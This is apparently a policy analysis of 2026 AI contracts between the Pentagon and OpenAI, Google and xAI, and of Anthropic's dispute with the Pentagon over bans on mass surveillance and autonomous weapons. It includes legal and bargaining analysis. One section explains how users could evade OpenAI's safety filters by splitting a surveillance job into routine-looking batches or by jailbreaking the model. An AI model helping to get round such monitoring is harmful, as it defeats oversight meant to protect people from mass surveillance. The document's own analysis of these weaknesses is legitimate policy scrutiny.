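OpenAI's agreement of 27 February allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", and the limits that follow mostly refer to existing law and Pentagon policy. OpenAI also announced three red lines, which are broader than the published clauses: its technology would not be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

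On weapons, the contract bars the system from directing autonomous weapons by itself "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Senator Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to Hegseth that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 asks for designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not mean that a person has to approve each strike. The clause therefore allows a weapon to choose its own targets wherever the rules do. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* identified this reliance on existing rules as the main difference from Anthropic, which wanted bans that held even for legal uses.

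OpenAI replied that its technical safeguards, its choice of where the models run, the contract and existing law together ensured that its models could not power autonomous weapons. The contract's one addition is that, by citing the directive's testing rule, it makes a requirement the Pentagon had set for itself a promise to OpenAI as well.

The surveillance clause of 27 February ruled out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities". The authorities are the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches, and several statutes, orders and directives on intelligence work. EFF, a digital-rights group, asked what "unconstrained" meant and who would decide. Almost any official programme has some written procedure that a government lawyer could call a constraint. Understanding AI added that all the laws OpenAI cited were in force before 2013, when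 Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency had been collecting the phone records of millions of Americans.

Data that the government buys was the hardest case. Asked whether the Pentagon might use OpenAI's models to analyse commercially available data on a large scale, Katrina Mulligan, who leads the company's national security work, replied that the Pentagon had "no legal authority to do this". But the Defense Intelligence Agency had bought location data from Americans' smartphones without a warrant. The agency wrote in an internal memo that it did not think a 2018 Supreme Court ruling on location records from phone companies applied to data on sale. In Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026), an expert from the Center for Democracy & Technology likewise said that the law does not currently restrict buying such data and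 analysing it with AI. Mulligan's answer therefore seems to have been wrong, or at least to reflect a view of the law that one of the Pentagon's own agencies did not share.

The addition of 2 March, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also printed, bars the department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals. Another sentence says the department understands this to cover deliberate tracking or monitoring, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Tillipman attributed the change to public backlash, including a user boycott and an open letter from hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees. If she is right, pressure from people outside the negotiation led the company to ask for the new wording, and its standing as a supplier allowed it to get that wording into the contract.

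Lawyers disagreed about how much the addition achieved. Charlie Bullock, whom Mowshowitz quoted, called it a significant improvement on surveillance that did nothing about weapons. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, thought that if the department acted in good faith, the ban on using commercial data went further than current law. He then considered how an "evil" government lawyer might get around it. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which the clause cites, defines surveillance as intercepting communications, so this lawyer would say that studying purchased records is not surveillance. The lawyer would also say that "tracking" and "monitoring" mean following someone over time, so a single search is neither.

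Carson's imaginary lawyer would have trouble getting around the addition's explicit mention of commercially acquired information, because courts are reluctant to read a contract so that some of its words have no effect. The word "intentionally" offers the lawyer a better argument. Tillipman worried that the ban might apply only when someone sets out to monitor Americans, and not when information about them emerges from a wider task. Suppose an analyst asks the model to map a foreign agent's contacts in a purchased dataset, and the answer includes profiles of 300 Americans. The government has long described the collection of Americans' messages in foreign surveillance as incidental, as EFF noted, and it could describe these profiles the same way. OpenAI says the new language makes the ban on domestic surveillance explicit. This answers the criticism about purchased data but not Tillipman's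 concern about information that emerges as a by-product of other work.

### Can a contract freeze the law?

Because so much of OpenAI's contract refers to other rules, it matters whether later changes to those rules also change the contract's limits. OpenAI wrote that the contract refers to laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so that later changes could not loosen it. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) cited 150 years of Supreme Court decisions to argue instead that "lawful purposes" refers to the law when the system is used, not when the contract was signed.

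The best evidence for OpenAI's position is that the contract dates Directive 3000.09 to 25 January 2023. Mowshowitz thought this might lock in that version of the directive, but he saw no such case for the surveillance paragraph. Even for weapons the argument is weak, because the date appears in the sentence about testing, while the sentence about human control refers only to an undated "Department policy".

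Hegseth can change Pentagon policy himself, whereas changing a statute would take Congress. In his January memorandum, he also told Michael to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not found in statute, including Directive 3000.09. Nothing public shows that the board has waived it. OpenAI could have avoided doubt about which version of the policy applies by adding words such as "as in force on the date of signature", and may have done so in an unpublished part of the contract.

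### Hosting, filters and cleared staff

OpenAI's better argument is that it can limit how its models are used without going to court. It runs its models only in the cloud, keeps what it calls "full discretion" over its safety stack (the training, filters and monitoring that limit what a model does), and places security-cleared staff alongside military users.

Cloud-only hosting means that OpenAI does not install its models on edge devices, the computers inside a drone or vehicle. The company argued that fully autonomous weapons would need edge deployment. That is true of a drone that has lost its radio link, but a model in a data centre can send instructions to a drone that still has one. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thought the restriction made no difference because such uses would run in the cloud anyway. Understanding AI judged that today's frontier models need too much computing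 power to fit comfortably inside a drone, so the Pentagon gives up little by accepting the limit. One project in Hegseth's strategy, Agent Network, would develop AI agents for managing battles "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it). Much of that work could run in a data centre.

Hosting gives OpenAI a chance to see what users do, which Anthropic did not have. OpenAI wrote that it could run and update classifiers, programs that sort requests and flag or block some of them, to check for itself that nobody crossed its red lines. It also said that other developers had relied mainly on usage policies in national security work. The August ruling largely supports OpenAI's comparison with Anthropic on this point.

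Tillipman asked what happens if OpenAI's safety stack blocks a lawful use. The contract allows all lawful purposes, but OpenAI says it controls the filters, and the published text does not settle which takes precedence. Mowshowitz reported that people on both sides of Anthropic's negotiations believed an all-lawful-use clause would make it illegal to build a safety stack that refused lawful requests, though he did not vouch for it. At a staff meeting, in remarks Tillipman quoted, Altman said he hoped that having the best models would make the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". This suggests that OpenAI is relying more on the government's tolerance than on a right to block lawful uses.

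A disputed clause shows what the Pentagon wanted from its contract with OpenAI. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reported that a released version of the contract defined "OpenAI Mission Models" as national security models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said this was an early draft, that it had rejected the wording, and that the department had agreed to remove it. The government's lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The Pentagon has since said that no active contract with OpenAI contains the phrase. The 27 February version has the same heading, but the government has redacted everything under it.

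If OpenAI's account is correct, this is one of the clearest cases of influence on record, since the Pentagon proposed a term that would have weakened the safeguards and dropped it because the supplier objected. Outsiders cannot check what replaced the term because the text is redacted.

Filters can also fail when they are working as designed. Understanding AI pointed out that a surveillance programme would naturally divide its work among many copies of a model, each of which might see too little to recognise the whole. *Mass surveillance red lines and a crazy weekend*, a defence of the deal from inside OpenAI, argued that the filters need not be perfect because mass surveillance involves so many requests. If they caught only one forbidden request in a thousand, a programme that sent 100,000 would still trigger them about a hundred times. This argument works only if each request has some chance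 of looking suspicious. If users break the job into pieces that all look like routine data cleaning, the filters may miss every one. A commenter also objected that safeguards without legal backing invite the department to try to "jailbreak" the model, or word requests to get past its refusals.

Cleared staff might spot what a filter misses. The amendment of 27 February provides for OpenAI engineers inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations. Their job is to help government employees install and use the system, not to audit it. Understanding AI doubted that they would report a classified programme, because doing so could ruin their careers and expose them to legal liability. Altman told employees at the same staff meeting, "You do not get to make operational decisions". The amendment's "System Oversight" section might give staff a safe way to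 raise concerns, but the government has redacted all of it.

### What a developer can do about a breach

OpenAI said it could end the contract if the government broke its terms. Tillipman found this unsatisfying because the government would already have used the technology in the forbidden way by the time the company withdrew it. Under ordinary federal contracts, a supplier usually has to keep working during a dispute, and if it wins months or years later, it usually gets money.

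Those rules may not apply to OpenAI's February deal. Papers obtained by The Intercept show that the deal amended the company's 2025 prototype agreement, which was an "other transaction". The Contract Disputes Act, which gives contractors their usual remedies, does not cover such agreements. OpenAI's rights to complain, suspend work or leave therefore depend on what it negotiated, and it has published none of the clauses that would contain them.

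Anthropic's position was worse in one respect because it could not switch the model off. Yet Tillipman thought the Pentagon preferred OpenAI's structure because it removed the risk that a supplier would disable a model during an operation. That explanation is hard to reconcile with OpenAI running and updating its own filters, unless the Pentagon expects them to block very little.

### Google, xAI and the agreements of May

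Google's terms are public only through a leak, which Reuters reported in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post but could not verify. Under the reported agreement, the Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". The parties agree that the system is not meant, and "should not be used", for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Google gets no "right to control or veto" lawful operational decisions, and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

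Google's wording is weaker than OpenAI's almost everywhere. "Should not" reads more like advice than a prohibition. The phrase about human oversight may also apply to surveillance, in which case the government could carry out mass surveillance as long as a person supervised it. OpenAI claims full discretion over its filters, whereas Google has apparently promised to change its own on request. In the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, a Google spokesperson defended the arrangement as access to commercial models, partly on Google's own infrastructure, under standard industry terms. Running the servers might let Google see some of how the military uses the model, but the reported terms give it little power to act on what it sees.

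xAI has published nothing comparable. Understanding AI described its deal as placing few restrictions on military use, and Altman predicted to his staff that xAI would tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want". A competitor's prediction is poor evidence of what a contract contains. The papers released so far on Google and xAI have no oversight section like OpenAI's, but The Intercept was still waiting for both companies' classified agreements, so the section may simply be in documents that nobody outside has seen.

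The Department of War used the phrase "lawful operational use" for its eight agreements of 1 May in a press release, and the contracts themselves may well contain further terms. One supplier said that its agreement required human oversight in certain situations, according to Emirates 24|7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX*. In a letter to Hegseth, Warren requested the full texts and asked whether all eight companies had the same terms, how those terms differed from the ones in xAI's February contract, and whether OpenAI's February wording still applied in May.

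### Three uses tested against the contracts

The table applies the known wording to three uses. For the May agreements it uses only the announced phrase.

| Agreement | Profiling residents from bought location data | Ranking targets for a human to approve | Steering armed drones without a human | Who outside the government might notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's usage policy | Barred | Allowed | Barred | Perhaps the partner that runs the platform |
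| OpenAI, 27 February | Unclear | Allowed | Barred on board the drone, unclear from the cloud | OpenAI's filters and cleared staff |
| OpenAI, with the 2 March addition | Barred if deliberate | Allowed | As on 27 February | OpenAI's filters and cleared staff |
| Google, as reported | Unclear | Allowed with "appropriate" oversight | Unclear | Perhaps Google, where it runs the servers |
| xAI | Unclear (no text) | Probably allowed | Unclear (no text) | Unknown |
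| "Lawful operational use" | Allowed where lawful | Allowed where lawful | Allowed where lawful | Unknown |

A military command could buy a year of phone-location records for an American city, and an analyst could ask a model to work out where each phone's owner sleeps, works and worships. Anthropic's policy forbids this under any ordinary meaning of mass surveillance, but Anthropic would not find out. OpenAI's February text leaves room to argue that monitoring under written rules is not "unconstrained". The March addition mostly rules out that argument, unless the analyst says the aim was to find a foreign agent and the other residents' profiles were incidental.

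If the buyer were the Defense Intelligence Agency, it should not have access to OpenAI's model, because, according to OpenAI, the Pentagon gave an assurance that its intelligence agencies would not use the service without a new agreement. The two published sentences of the addition do not mention this assurance, so it is unclear whether it is part of the contract. OpenAI's filters would have a fair chance of catching the analyst who asked for everything at once, but a much smaller chance if the analyst removed the names and sent the records in batches.

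Every contract text known to outsiders, including Anthropic's, allows AI to rank targets. Tillipman cited a Washington Post report that Claude was already generating proposed targets within Maven for the American campaign against Iran. The public version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise targets for drone strikes, so a military version would need looser safeguards to do this work.

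The human's approval separates this use from an autonomous weapon, but none of the published clauses sets a standard for that approval. An officer who approves 120 targets in an hour has an average of 30 seconds for each. The requests to the model would look the same whether the officer studied the evidence or clicked through the list, so no filter could detect the difference. Only people in the room would notice, and in some commands they might include an OpenAI engineer.

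Anthropic's policy bars using its model to steer armed drones without a human involved, and OpenAI's hosting arrangement prevents its model from running on the drone itself. If OpenAI's model instead sends commands from a data centre by radio, the contract forbids this only where the rules require human control. OpenAI's public red line is broader, so the company could set its filters to block this use. The parties would then have to settle whether the filters or the "all lawful purposes" clause took precedence. Under Google's reported terms, the government could instead ask the company to loosen its filters.

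For now the military has little reason to contest contract limits on using frontier models in autonomous weapons, since Understanding AI found these models poorly suited to fast and accurate targeting. In August The New York Times reported on fully autonomous drones that use machine-learning software running on Nvidia chips, according to The Intercept. Usage policies for Claude or ChatGPT don't apply to weapons that run on other developers' software.

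## Leverage: when a supplier can refuse

A supplier can write limits into a contract only if the customer accepts them, and a customer that objects can look for another supplier. Who gets their way depends on what each side would lose without a deal. The best-documented test of a frontier developer's leverage is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

### A small bargaining model

Suppose that a supplier will sell an AI model only with a restriction on its use, and an agency wants it without one. The AI model is worth *v* to the agency, and the best substitute is worth *s*. Switching costs *c*, which covers work such as rebuilding software and retraining staff. The restriction costs the agency *r* in uses it has to give up. Accepting it also costs *k*, because other suppliers may see the precedent and ask for restrictions of their own. (These letters have different meanings from those in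 the earlier inequality about whether a contract is worth signing.)

An agency that accepts the restriction ends up with *v* − *r* − *k*. One that breaks with the supplier ends up with *s* − *c*. It does better by accepting if

*r* + *k* < (*v* − *s*) + *c*

The right-hand side is the supplier's leverage. It is large when the AI model is far ahead of its competitors or hard to remove.

The supplier has something to lose too. Let *m* be what the restriction is worth to it, whether for reasons of principle, reputation or keeping its staff. If it holds out, it loses the profit from the contract, *p*, and may suffer a punishment, *q*, such as exclusion from other government work. It does better by holding out if

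*m* > *p* + *q*

The numbers in this table are invented and have no particular unit.

| Who decides | Values | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency with a weak substitute | *v* = 100, *s* = 70, *c* = 20, *r* = 10, *k* = 15 | 25 to accept, 50 to break | Accepts |
| Agency with a strong substitute | *v* = 100, *s* = 95, *c* = 5, *r* = 10, *k* = 15 | 25 to accept, 10 to break | Refuses |
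| Supplier facing no punishment | *m* = 40, *p* = 20, *q* = 0 | Restriction worth 40, refusal costs 20 | Holds out |
| Supplier facing heavy punishment | *m* = 40, *p* = 20, *q* = 50 | Restriction worth 40, refusal costs 70 | Gives in |

When the agency has only a weak substitute and the supplier faces heavy punishment for refusing, each side would give in if it were sure the other would not. The outcome then depends on which side can convince the other that it won't give in. An agency can do this by setting a public deadline that would be embarrassing to abandon, and a supplier can do it by announcing a principle.

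### The talks, from autumn 2025 to February 2026

The Pentagon had used Claude under Anthropic's restrictions since 2024, apparently without objecting to them. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a federal appeals court, dates the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" to September 2025, during the talks about GenAI.mil. The dispute narrowed to the two bans that Anthropic would not drop. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, thought it absurd for a company to sell AI to the department but not let it do "Department of War things" (Fortune, 2026).

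Michael and Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract wording from 4 December to 4 March. The talks started badly at the 4 December meeting, which Michael later cited as evidence that Anthropic wanted an "approval role". Anthropic denied ever asking for one. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reported another quarrel from early December, in which Michael was outraged by Amodei's answer to a hypothetical about using Anthropic's models to help stop hypersonic missiles heading for the United States.

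The missile case is a reasonable challenge to any fixed ban, because nobody can list every emergency in advance. An exception for defensive weapons might have addressed it, and Amodei seems to have tried to distinguish them from offensive ones. Michael replied that there was "no distinction in our world" between the two, according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026).

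In January, after weeks of silence, Michael wrote that he hoped to hear Amodei's "revised POV". Amodei repeated his red lines, and on 15 January he explained them in detail. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a surveillance task might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. He wrote that the proposals came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave, "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's operational expertise. Michael called the guardrails "just not workable" and offered Anthropic "one more chance to align on core principles".

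Both sides were also arguing in public. Amodei published an essay in January that called for "bright red lines" against AI abuses within democracies, and he discussed the same subject with The New York Times on 12 February. News reports quoted Hegseth as saying that the Pentagon would not use models that "won't allow you to fight wars". According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), the Pentagon was pressing four leading developers for the same terms at the time. The publicity made a compromise harder, because the others would have noticed any exception for Anthropic and could have cited it as a precedent.

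That report appeared on 15 February. That evening, Amodei emailed Michael with "a few points of clarification" after they had met, according to Internal Tech Emails, a newsletter that publishes company documents from court filings. A day later, Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) cited an anonymous source saying that senior defence officials had been frustrated with Anthropic for some time and welcomed the chance for a public fight. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the talks were productive and in good faith. If the source was right, some officials saw a break as an opportunity to make a point to other suppliers, and the prospect of losing Claude would have deterred them less.

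Claude's use in a military operation caused further distrust. An Anthropic executive made a comment about it to a software company that supports Pentagon operations. Michael took the comment as questioning a use that the existing terms clearly allowed, at a time when American forces were fighting. The district court found no evidence showing whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability to do the job, the law or ethics of the operation, or something else. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the break that the company had no objection to it.

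Even so, the incident could reasonably have alarmed a military customer. If a supplier asks about one operation, commanders may wonder whether it will object to the next. But a developer that cannot see how the military uses its model has few ways to learn about failures except by asking.

### The February ultimatum

On 24 February Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, met Hegseth in Washington. According to Heck's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said that the Pentagon had many other vendors, that none of them had ever raised such concerns, and that none would ever hold "any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses".

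He also threatened that the Pentagon might designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its affiliates or any other agency. Alternatively, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies to supply what national defence needs, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

Both threats put pressure on Anthropic to supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms, even though they imply contradictory views of Claude. The Pentagon could hardly think the same product too dangerous to buy and too important to do without. Exclusion makes refusing more damaging to the supplier. Compulsion would take away the supplier's leverage entirely, because the agency would get the model whether or not the supplier agreed.

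On 26 February, Amodei rejected what the Pentagon had called its "best and final offer", according to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026). He also gave up some of Anthropic's leverage by publicly offering to help with "a smooth transition" if the Pentagon chose another supplier, and to keep the company's models available "for as long as required" on the terms it had proposed. He had already made similar offers in private.

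Amodei promised an orderly handover, which made it easier for the Pentagon to switch suppliers. A company bargaining as hard as possible would have let the Pentagon worry about losing access to new versions of Claude mid-campaign. But the promise made sense, because soldiers were relying on the model and a threat to withdraw it would have confirmed the Pentagon's fear of depending on Anthropic.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out. Hegseth acted shortly after the deadline passed, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). He directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic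 a supply-chain risk and told military contractors to end "any commercial activity" with it. He also said Anthropic would continue to serve the Pentagon for up to six months.

The negotiations continued anyway. On 2 March, Michael wrote a four-page memo that described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat, and Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft. "I think we are very close here," he wrote, adding that he was running out of time. Later that day, Anthropic received Hegseth's letter announcing the designation.

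Accounts of what happened next conflict. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei said he had been having "productive conversations" with the Pentagon over several days, and that Michael then posted that there was no active negotiation. Meanwhile, The Information had published a memo in which Amodei told staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater". The leak may have made a late agreement less likely, but it could not have caused the designation, which Hegseth had signed the day before.

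District Judge Rita Lin concluded that the government was negotiating with Anthropic by email while punishing it for its public criticism, and that the government might well have quietly made a deal once the punishment was over. Government lawyers argued that the Pentagon would have stopped negotiating if its real objection had been to Anthropic's speech.

Whichever is right, the email of 4 March suggests that the Pentagon might have accepted some wording on the two red lines. The email is not conclusive, because negotiators also commonly say that a deal is close and time is short to get the other side to sign.

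### Two accounts of the break

In the Pentagon's account, the main problem was dependence on a supplier it could not trust. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Michael used that phrase for the point when defence leaders realised how indispensable Anthropic had become and saw the risk of losing access. In his memo of 2 March, he wrote that the risk had grown in stages: Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, then asked for an approval role, then used the press against the Pentagon during private talks, and finally questioned a military use of its model.

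Michael also told a podcast that Boeing was welcome to build commercial jets with Claude but not fighters, because Anthropic was "so wedded to their own policy preferences" that he could not trust the outputs, Semafor reported. The government's lawyers later argued that guardrails Anthropic had not disclosed might endanger soldiers and civilians, according to Lawfare.

A developer shapes a model's behaviour through training, and no test can cover every situation in which the model might refuse or give skewed advice, so a commander has good reason to want a supplier that shares the mission. But this concern applies to every developer. The government conceded in court that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case against Anthropic in particular rested on whether the company could be trusted.

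Anthropic pointed out that the Pentagon had accepted the restrictions before. Amodei told officials that he knew of no case in which the restrictions had obstructed a military operation. The company said it had never disputed the Pentagon's right to choose another supplier. It also argued that a real saboteur would have accepted the Pentagon's terms and then secretly undermined its systems, instead of objecting openly. This is a strong reply to the charge of sabotage but a weaker one to the worry about dependence, because a supplier with honest intentions can still refuse something its customer urgently needs.

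If Amodei was right about past operations, the restriction had barely hindered the Pentagon up to then. The Pentagon could still expect it to become more of a hindrance as models improve and more weapons use them. In April three appeals judges, citing Hegseth's January memorandum, noted that Anthropic had barred uses that the department "recently deemed essential". The memorandum did not name a planned operation that the two bans would block.

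The precedent probably mattered more. In the invented example with a weak substitute, the Pentagon would lose 50 by breaking with Anthropic and 10 by accepting the restriction. It would refuse the restriction only if avoiding the precedent was worth more than 40 to it. An exception would have undermined Hegseth's order on "any lawful use" terms within weeks of his giving it. It is also possible that he overestimated the substitutes, since he was boasting of his many other vendors when Claude was the only frontier model on the classified networks.

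### Replacing Claude

Some agencies and defence start-ups dropped Claude quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access on 27 February, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. An investor at J2 Ventures said ten of its companies had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. Switching is easy for an office that mainly uses a model as a chatbot.

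Replacing Claude was harder on the Pentagon's classified systems. One defence official had told Axios that disentangling it would be a "huge pain in the ass", and Palantir, which used Claude in its most sensitive military work, needed a new supplier. The Pentagon was also at war with Iran, and its forces kept using Claude after Trump's order, as the six-month phase-out allowed. TechRepublic's *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* described uses such as organising logistics data and finding gaps in supply chains.

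The Star's *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that, a few weeks into the phase-out, some military users were delaying the change and others were preparing to go back to Claude if the dispute ended. One IT contractor called Claude "the best", complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers, and said the department's career IT staff hated the move because they had only just got military users comfortable with AI. Losing those habits is part of what makes switching suppliers difficult, though it does not appear in any budget.

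On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer set a limit of 180 days for replacing Claude, which ran out on 1 September. *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026) reported that in early June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements. The department missed the deadline, but not by much. On 10 September Michael estimated that about 90 per cent of the classified work had already moved, and he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month.

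The 90 per cent figure is hard to interpret because nobody has published how the Pentagon counted. A share of users could differ greatly from a share of programs or computing time. Michael also said all the work on Maven had moved "months ago". The BBC reported in October that Claude had remained in that system, so the changeover was probably messier than he made it sound.

Vincent reported that, according to Michael, Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok "way faster than both of them". This could be consistent with what users said in March, since OpenAI and xAI had released better models by then. But Michael had led the break with Anthropic and had reason to present it as a success. The Next Web also reported that financial disclosures showed he had held shares in xAI. An independent comparison of the models on the Pentagon's own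 tasks would be better evidence, but the department has not published one.

The six months of replacement work suggest that Anthropic had real leverage in February 2026, but only for a limited time. Although the Pentagon could not immediately remove Claude from its most important systems, it could keep using Claude while it prepared substitutes. The break therefore disrupted its work much less than a sudden loss of access would have.

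Using leverage also tends to reduce it, because the customer learns the risk of depending on one supplier. Michael said in September that relying on a single model had been a mistake, with or without the dispute with Anthropic. Now that the Pentagon has several suppliers on its classified networks, its position is closer to the second row of the table, where the substitute is worth 95 and switching costs 5. The next developer to ask for a restriction will have less leverage, unless its model can do something the others cannot. Federal agencies' interest in Anthropic's Mythos model, even after the ban, suggests that a lead in capability can restore some leverage.

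### What refusing cost Anthropic

The Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's agreement, which was worth up to $200 million, but the threatened punishment was far larger. Anthropic estimated that, if the exclusion from federal and defence work took full effect, it would lose 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. It put the total loss for 2026 at "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about the orders, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

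Refusing also brought in new customers. Fortune (2026) reported that more than a million people a day signed up for Claude in the week after the break, and that it became the top AI app in Apple's store in more than 20 countries. In their April order, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, the three appeals judges saw some evidence that Anthropic had gained financially from its refusal, but they also accepted that the company might suffer significant losses, especially if other agencies removed Claude too.

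This goodwill can change a supplier's decision. Suppose the refusal brings in customers worth 35, again an invented number. The supplier that faced heavy punishment would then lose 20 + 50 − 35 = 35 by holding out. This is less than the 40 the restriction is worth to it, so it would no longer give in.

Anthropic could not have known on 26 February how the public would react, so its refusal remains good evidence that it valued the two restrictions highly. The refusal may be a weaker guide to what other suppliers would do, because Anthropic sells to consumers, who could reward it within days. A company that sells mainly to defence contractors would suffer the same punishment with little of that reward.

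### Could suppliers have refused together?

The Pentagon's leverage over Anthropic came partly from the other developers. If all four developers had refused "all lawful purposes", the best substitute might have been a weaker model that the military ran itself. Suppose this model was worth 60 and switching to it meant a loss of 20. The Pentagon would then lose (100 − 60) + 20 = 60 by breaking with all four. Even if the precedent did twice as much harm as before, the Pentagon would lose only 10 + 30 = 40 by accepting the restriction, so it would do better to accept.

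Suppliers might not all hold out for the restriction. The next table shows the payoffs for a supplier choosing at the same time as one competitor. It uses the earlier invented numbers (*p* = 20, *q* = 50) and leaves out public goodwill. If both hold out, the agency accepts the restriction and both keep their contracts. If only one signs, it wins the other's business as well.

| Supplier and its choice | Competitor holds out | Competitor signs |
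|---|---|---|
| Values the restriction at 40, holds out | 60 | −10 |
| Values the restriction at 40, signs | 40 | 20 |
| Values the restriction at 5, holds out | 25 | −45 |
| Values the restriction at 5, signs | 40 | 20 |

A supplier that values the restriction at 40 does best if both hold out, but it will sign if it expects its competitor to sign. Two such suppliers could succeed in holding out if they trusted each other. A supplier that values the restriction at only 5 is better off signing whether or not its competitor does. A single uncommitted supplier can therefore defeat a joint refusal if its model is good enough for the agency.

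Events in February fit this pattern fairly well. According to a headline collected by Frontier Voices, Altman said on 27 February that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" the same day. It could say that its filters and cloud hosting protected the red lines instead, but its agreement also gave the Pentagon a strong substitute for Anthropic just when Anthropic most needed the Pentagon not to have one.

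If OpenAI had refused, Anthropic might still have lost its terms, because xAI was also willing to supply the classified networks. But breaking with Anthropic would have been harder, because the complaints about Grok's inconsistent answers would have mattered more if it had been the only replacement available in March.

American antitrust law is another obstacle, because it restricts agreements between competitors about the terms on which they will sell, even to a government. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had jointly refused to take on poor defendants until the city raised their fees. Courts might be more lenient about a joint refusal over safety than one over pay, but few companies would want to test this while the Pentagon was threatening them. Each developer can lawfully adopt the same red line on its own, and developers can lobby Congress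 together for a law, which would also bind any company that would otherwise have signed the contract.

The industry did act together against the punishment. In April 2026 several trade associations filed a joint brief, TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026), in Anthropic's appeal, and employees of OpenAI and Google supported the company in a personal capacity. In the California case, trade associations described "a compliance crisis" among their members and feared that the government could do the same to them without any findings or process. Competitors could unite on this point more easily because none of them had to give up a sale. If they succeed in limiting what the government can do to a supplier that refuses, refusing will be less risky for every supplier, though suppliers will be no harder to replace.

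## What the state may do to a supplier that refuses

A government that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from someone else. Nobody in the litigation over Claude, including Anthropic, disputed this. The lawsuits were about whether the Pentagon could also keep Claude out of its contractors' work, whether the President could cut Anthropic off from agencies that have nothing to do with defence, and whether the Secretary of Defense could tell private firms to stop dealing with it. The answers determine how much any developer risks by saying no to a government it supplies.

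One way to tell a buyer's decision from a punishment is to compare the supplier's position afterward with its position before it sold to the government. Losing a contract puts a company roughly back where it was before winning it, but a company ends up worse off than if it had never sold to the government when officials order its other customers to drop it.

It can be hard to tell an ordinary purchasing decision from a punishment. If the Pentagon stopped buying Claude directly, it would still get Claude whenever a contractor such as Palantir built it into other software, so an ordinary buyer might have good reason to ban Claude from subcontracts too. But even ending a contract can be a punishment. The Supreme Court held in 1996 that the First Amendment limits when officials may drop a contractor because of what it has said. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District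 of California asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract purely to stop public criticism of the President would be unconstitutional. According to the court, the lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no.

### The two statutes

The Pentagon could have wound down its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary procurement channels, as the Yale Journal on Regulation pointed out. Instead, Hegseth's 3 March determination relied on two laws that let officials exclude a supplier whose products endanger national security.

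Congress passed the first of these laws, now 10 U.S.C. § 3252, because it worried in 2010 that a globalised technology industry had left military networks open to attack. The law is aimed at "an adversary" who might sabotage a national security system, build harmful functions into it or "otherwise subvert" it. In its 2012 instructions, the Pentagon described the threat as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

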